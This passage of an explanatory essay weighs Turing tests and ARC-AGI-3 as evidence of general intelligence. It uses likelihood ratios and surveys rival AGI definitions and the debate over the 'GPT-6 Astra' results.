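To update an opinion, multiply the odds before the result by this ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

The same calculation works for any two possibilities. Suppose a hidden witness is either ELIZA or a perfect imitation of a person, and the two are initially equally likely. A perfect imitation wins half its three-party games, while ELIZA won 17% of its fifteen-minute games in the study by Jones and Bergen. If the witness wins one fifteen-minute game, the ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.17, or about 3. The odds that it is the perfect imitation rise from 1:1 to about 3:1, which raises the probability from 50% to about 75%. In the five-minute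 games, ELIZA won 23% of the time, so the ratio is only about 2.2.

Several more wins would practically rule out ELIZA, but not every other system that lacks general intelligence. A language model with a good persona prompt might chat very well and still be unable to learn a new card game. The following table therefore compares a system that has general intelligence with a modern language model that doesn't. The percentages are invented, and the last column assumes a 20% chance, before the test, that the system has general intelligence.

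| Result | Chance with general intelligence | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | New probability of general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a five-minute test | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Passes a demanding test | 60% | 3% | 20 | 83% |
| Fails a demanding test | 40% | 97% | 0.41 | 9% |
| Fails because it says it is an AI | 99% | 99% | 1 | 20% |

In this example, the demanding test is far stronger evidence even though a system with general intelligence is less likely to pass it. The ratio is high because systems without general intelligence almost never pass. As the last row shows, an ordinary chatbot's failure is weak evidence, because nearly every public chatbot would admit to being an AI, whatever its abilities.

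The same reasoning explains why a benchmark score becomes weaker evidence over time. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 would have been impressive in 2019, when no AI system came close. Since then, Cognizant's small model, which can't do anything else, has scored in the human range. A good score without general intelligence is now more likely, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

A middling score on ARC-AGI-3 is also somewhat weaker evidence than it used to be, because Tufa Labs' specially prepared system scored higher than GPT-6 Astra did with the Standard harness. Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter is stronger evidence, because no system built only for the games is known to have come near it. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra practiced on similar games, so any figure for that score's likelihood ratio would be a guess.

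### When the two tests disagree

GPT-4.5 shows that success on a Turing test doesn't guarantee success on ARC-AGI. With a persona prompt, it won most of its five-minute games. But the notes to the ARC Prize leaderboard list it among the models that answer in a single attempt, without extended reasoning, and such models did poorly even on the easy grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, but nobody seems to have published a Turing test of it. It might do well with a good persona prompt, though its habit of turning everything into compact algebra would be a handicap if it appeared in casual conversation.

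Many mental abilities go together in people, so a short test of a few can predict how someone will do at others. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that IQ tests often predict academic and career success in rich countries, but that AI systems' abilities don't go together in the same way. Someone who can charm a stranger for five minutes can almost certainly learn a simple video game, but we can't assume this about a language model.

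Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test has changed as machines have improved. In 1950, a lack of intelligence may have seemed the main obstacle to passing for human, so Turing imagined questions about sums, chess and poetry. Now that machines handle such questions well, judges look for other signs of a person. Jones and Bergen therefore interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness, which intelligence alone isn't enough to achieve. They regard the result as one kind of evidence about intelligence and think that no single test could be decisive.

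| | Demanding Turing test | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer whatever an expert asks, as a person would | Work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game in few moves |
| Range | Anything people can discuss or share as text and images | Games that use only basic ideas, such as objects and counting |
| How a system could succeed without general intelligence | Judges miss the signs of a skilled imitation | The developer trained it on many similar games |
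| How a system with general intelligence could fail | It seems too able or too honest to be human | The harness discards its reasoning between moves |

Success on both tests would be better evidence of general intelligence than success on either alone, because it would rule out systems that can only converse or only play games. It wouldn't rule out a system that switches between a conversation program and a game-playing program behind the same chat window. A judge could check for this by explaining a new game in ordinary language, playing it with the witness and then asking what other situation it resembles. Such a system would probably struggle to connect the game with the rest of the conversation. The specimen protocol includes a similar check on its third day.

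### Rival definitions

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often mean different things by the term. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. This follows Chollet's view that intelligence lies in learning rather than in skill. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system that had learned every office job from enormous amounts of data might meet Ng's definition but not ARC Prize's, because it needed far more practice than a person would.

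The definitions also differ in the range of human abilities they cover. "Any skill" seems to include riding a bicycle and calming a frightened child, while "any intellectual task" excludes at least riding a bicycle.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed defining general intelligence by assessing a system's abilities one at a time. Unlike a single pass mark, this prevents a very strong ability from hiding a very weak one. For example, a system that excelled at mathematics but couldn't form lasting memories would have an obvious gap. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which abilities to include and how much each should count.

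The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that "general intelligence" doesn't exist and that there are only trade-offs between different kinds of intelligence, according to King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence*. She argues that current AI is good at exploiting, which means achieving a set goal, but lacks the curiosity, play and causal learning that children use to explore.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are a partial answer to Gopnik. Astra had to work out what each game was about before it could win, and it did so in fewer moves than people. But it explored because the software instructed it to try to win, while a child will push buttons with no prize in view. The results show that Astra can explore to reach a goal, but they aren't evidence of the spontaneous curiosity Gopnik describes.

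*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) takes the disagreement as a reason to give up AGI as the field's main goal. It argues that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to explain why their goals are worth pursuing and who should choose them. This is good advice about planning research, but there is still the practical question of what a given system can do.

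### The case that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued in a Nature Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that language models already had it. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. Erika Johnson of the same university summarizes their case.

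They first argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. It also doesn't require a human way of thinking, abilities beyond those of people, or a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. Models that invent facts could still be generally intelligent, they argue, because people have false memories and biases too.

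Chen and his colleagues then assess the evidence in three tiers, much as we would with a person. The lowest tier, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers and have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do.

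Their insistence on a human standard is fair, because critics who demand perfect reliability are asking for more than any employee delivers. Their assumption that evidence from the expert tier will carry over to simpler tasks, as it usually does for people, is weaker. ARC-AGI-3 came out the month after the article, and the best models did far worse on it than untrained members of the public. A person with several PhDs and an olympiad medal would be very unlikely to do so badly. So in February the models were still much worse than people at learning unfamiliar rules, and the examinations and competitions hadn't revealed this.

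That gap had largely closed by September, at least in games of this kind. The results from the end of the year therefore support Chen and colleagues' conclusion better than those they had when they wrote it.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to inferring intelligence from behavior at all. He argues that because people built language models and know how they generate text, that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's behavior goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

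This standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained human behavior completely in terms of brain cells, nobody would conclude that people weren't intelligent. The standard also overstates how well anyone understands these systems. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, says in Johnson's account that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Knowing that a model predicts the next word doesn't explain how it solved a particular problem, any more than knowing that neurons fire explains how a chess player found a move. Block's lookup machine lacks intelligence for a more specific reason, that other people thought of its answers beforehand.

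### The quarrel over Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, its president, Greg Brockman, posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, objected within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

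Huang had made a similar claim before, using a definition of AGI that few others would accept. According to R&D World, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved if an AI agent could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By this standard, a system could count as AGI after one lucky success, which would be very little evidence of the range of things it could do.

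ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. It repeated the warning when Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, even though it had more reason than anyone to promote the score. It called the result meaningful progress toward generalization. Its definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, and the test covered 55 small games, so even a near-perfect score can't show that a system meets the definition.

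The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system reasons about and adapts to new problems, which is only part of human intelligence. He added that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

In a post quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that Astra looked impressive and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra appeared to build them. ARC Prize's description of Astra's notes supports the view that it did, although the notes show only what Astra wrote down.

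Forrester, a research and advisory company, compares Huang's post to marketing and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped develop the ability-by-ability definition, but in the argument over Astra he turned to ten requirements from a bet. Forrester thinks several of them describe superintelligence, or ability well beyond any person's. If so, they are a poor test of human-level intelligence. Marcus's complaint about Huang doesn't depend on them, though, since anyone who announces AGI should at least say what the term means.

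Marcus is harsher about the Turing test. In *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* (Communications of the ACM), he accepts that language models arguably pass it, but calls them "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the ELIZA effect. He worries that people are betting huge sums on AGI being close, in large part because chatbots seem human. The short tests justify some of that worry, because passing a five-minute test has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. They don't show that passing a test lasting several days would be equally weak evidence.

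### Giving up the human yardstick

*The next Turing tests*, an August 2026 article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors, rejects the terms of this dispute and argues against treating AI progress as a ladder with human-level intelligence as one of the rungs. According to CHIA's summary, it proposes that evaluators look at three other things. "Diversity" is whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. "Partnership" is whether people who work with the system become more capable or lose their skills. "Systemicity" is the system's wider and longer-term effects on society.

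Hernández-Orallo had already argued in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020) against using people either as the standard for AI or as its judges.

A hospital choosing software to read X-rays needs to know which fractures the software misses and whether the radiologists will stop looking carefully. Whether the software is AGI matters little. For decisions like this, the proposal in *Science* is clearly better than either test. It is less helpful for judging whether a system could replace people in nearly any job, because the most direct way to answer that question is to compare the system with people.

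The article recommends what to measure and takes no position on whether AGI has arrived, so a test score can't refute it. The other positions are easier to check. Vannacci, Marcus and Ng have stated conditions that a system would have to meet. The remaining entries in the table are inferred from each side's definition or argument.

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize: Astra is progress but not AGI | A lasting failure to find any skill that people still learn more efficiently |
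| Chen and colleagues: language models already have general intelligence | Ordinary thinking tasks that most adults can learn and the models can't |
| Vannacci: behavior alone doesn't establish AGI | Behavior that the known mechanism can't fully explain |
| Marcus: nobody has shown that AGI has arrived | A system that meets the ten requirements in his bet |
| Ng: companies claim AGI by lowering the bar | A system that does several days of unfamiliar work as well as a skilled professional |
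| Gopnik: there is no general intelligence, only trade-offs | Systems that get better at exploring and exploiting together, with no cost to either |

Ng adds that a failure by every system in his test would be useful too, because it would calm exaggerated expectations.

### What neither test covers

Turing deliberately left the body out of his game, and the ARC-AGI-3 player only presses keys and clicks on cells. IEEE Spectrum lists coordinating a body in an environment among the kinds of intelligence that most AI benchmarks miss. Whether this matters depends on the definition of general intelligence. If Hawking's example shows that a person can be intelligent with almost no movement, a machine can be too. But performance on either test shows very little about whether an AI system could work as a plumber.

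The tests cover social intelligence somewhat better. ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests it, apart from a few games in which objects seem to act with a purpose. A demanding Turing test gives a judge many chances to see whether a witness notices that she is upset or joking. But the witness deals with only one stranger, who is trying to expose it as a machine, and it never has to settle a family argument or earn a team's trust.

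Both tests are also short compared with most serious work. ARC-AGI-3's human testers had at most 30 minutes per game, and the specimen protocol gives a judge about ten hours with each witness. Someone who writes a book or starts a business has to keep going for months, drop plans that aren't working and remember why earlier decisions seemed sensible. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) considers a longer process in which a community, rather than a single judge, decides whether to regard a machine as intelligent. This would be closer to how colleagues come to respect each other's abilities, but it would be slow, and a chatbot can charm a community just as it can an individual.

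Neither test measures the ability to choose goals, which is probably the largest omission. A witness in a Turing test knows that it has to seem human. A player in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out the goal of each game, but the goal is fixed and the player knows that there is one. Scientists often don't know whether their problem has a solution, or whether a different problem would be a better use of their time.

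ARC Prize is exploring how its next benchmarks could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself. We could learn a great deal about a system's power from a good test of either, but such a test would fit less well with ARC Prize's own definition of AGI. Few ordinary people could improve a language model, so an AI system that failed the test might still be able to learn everything an ordinary person can.
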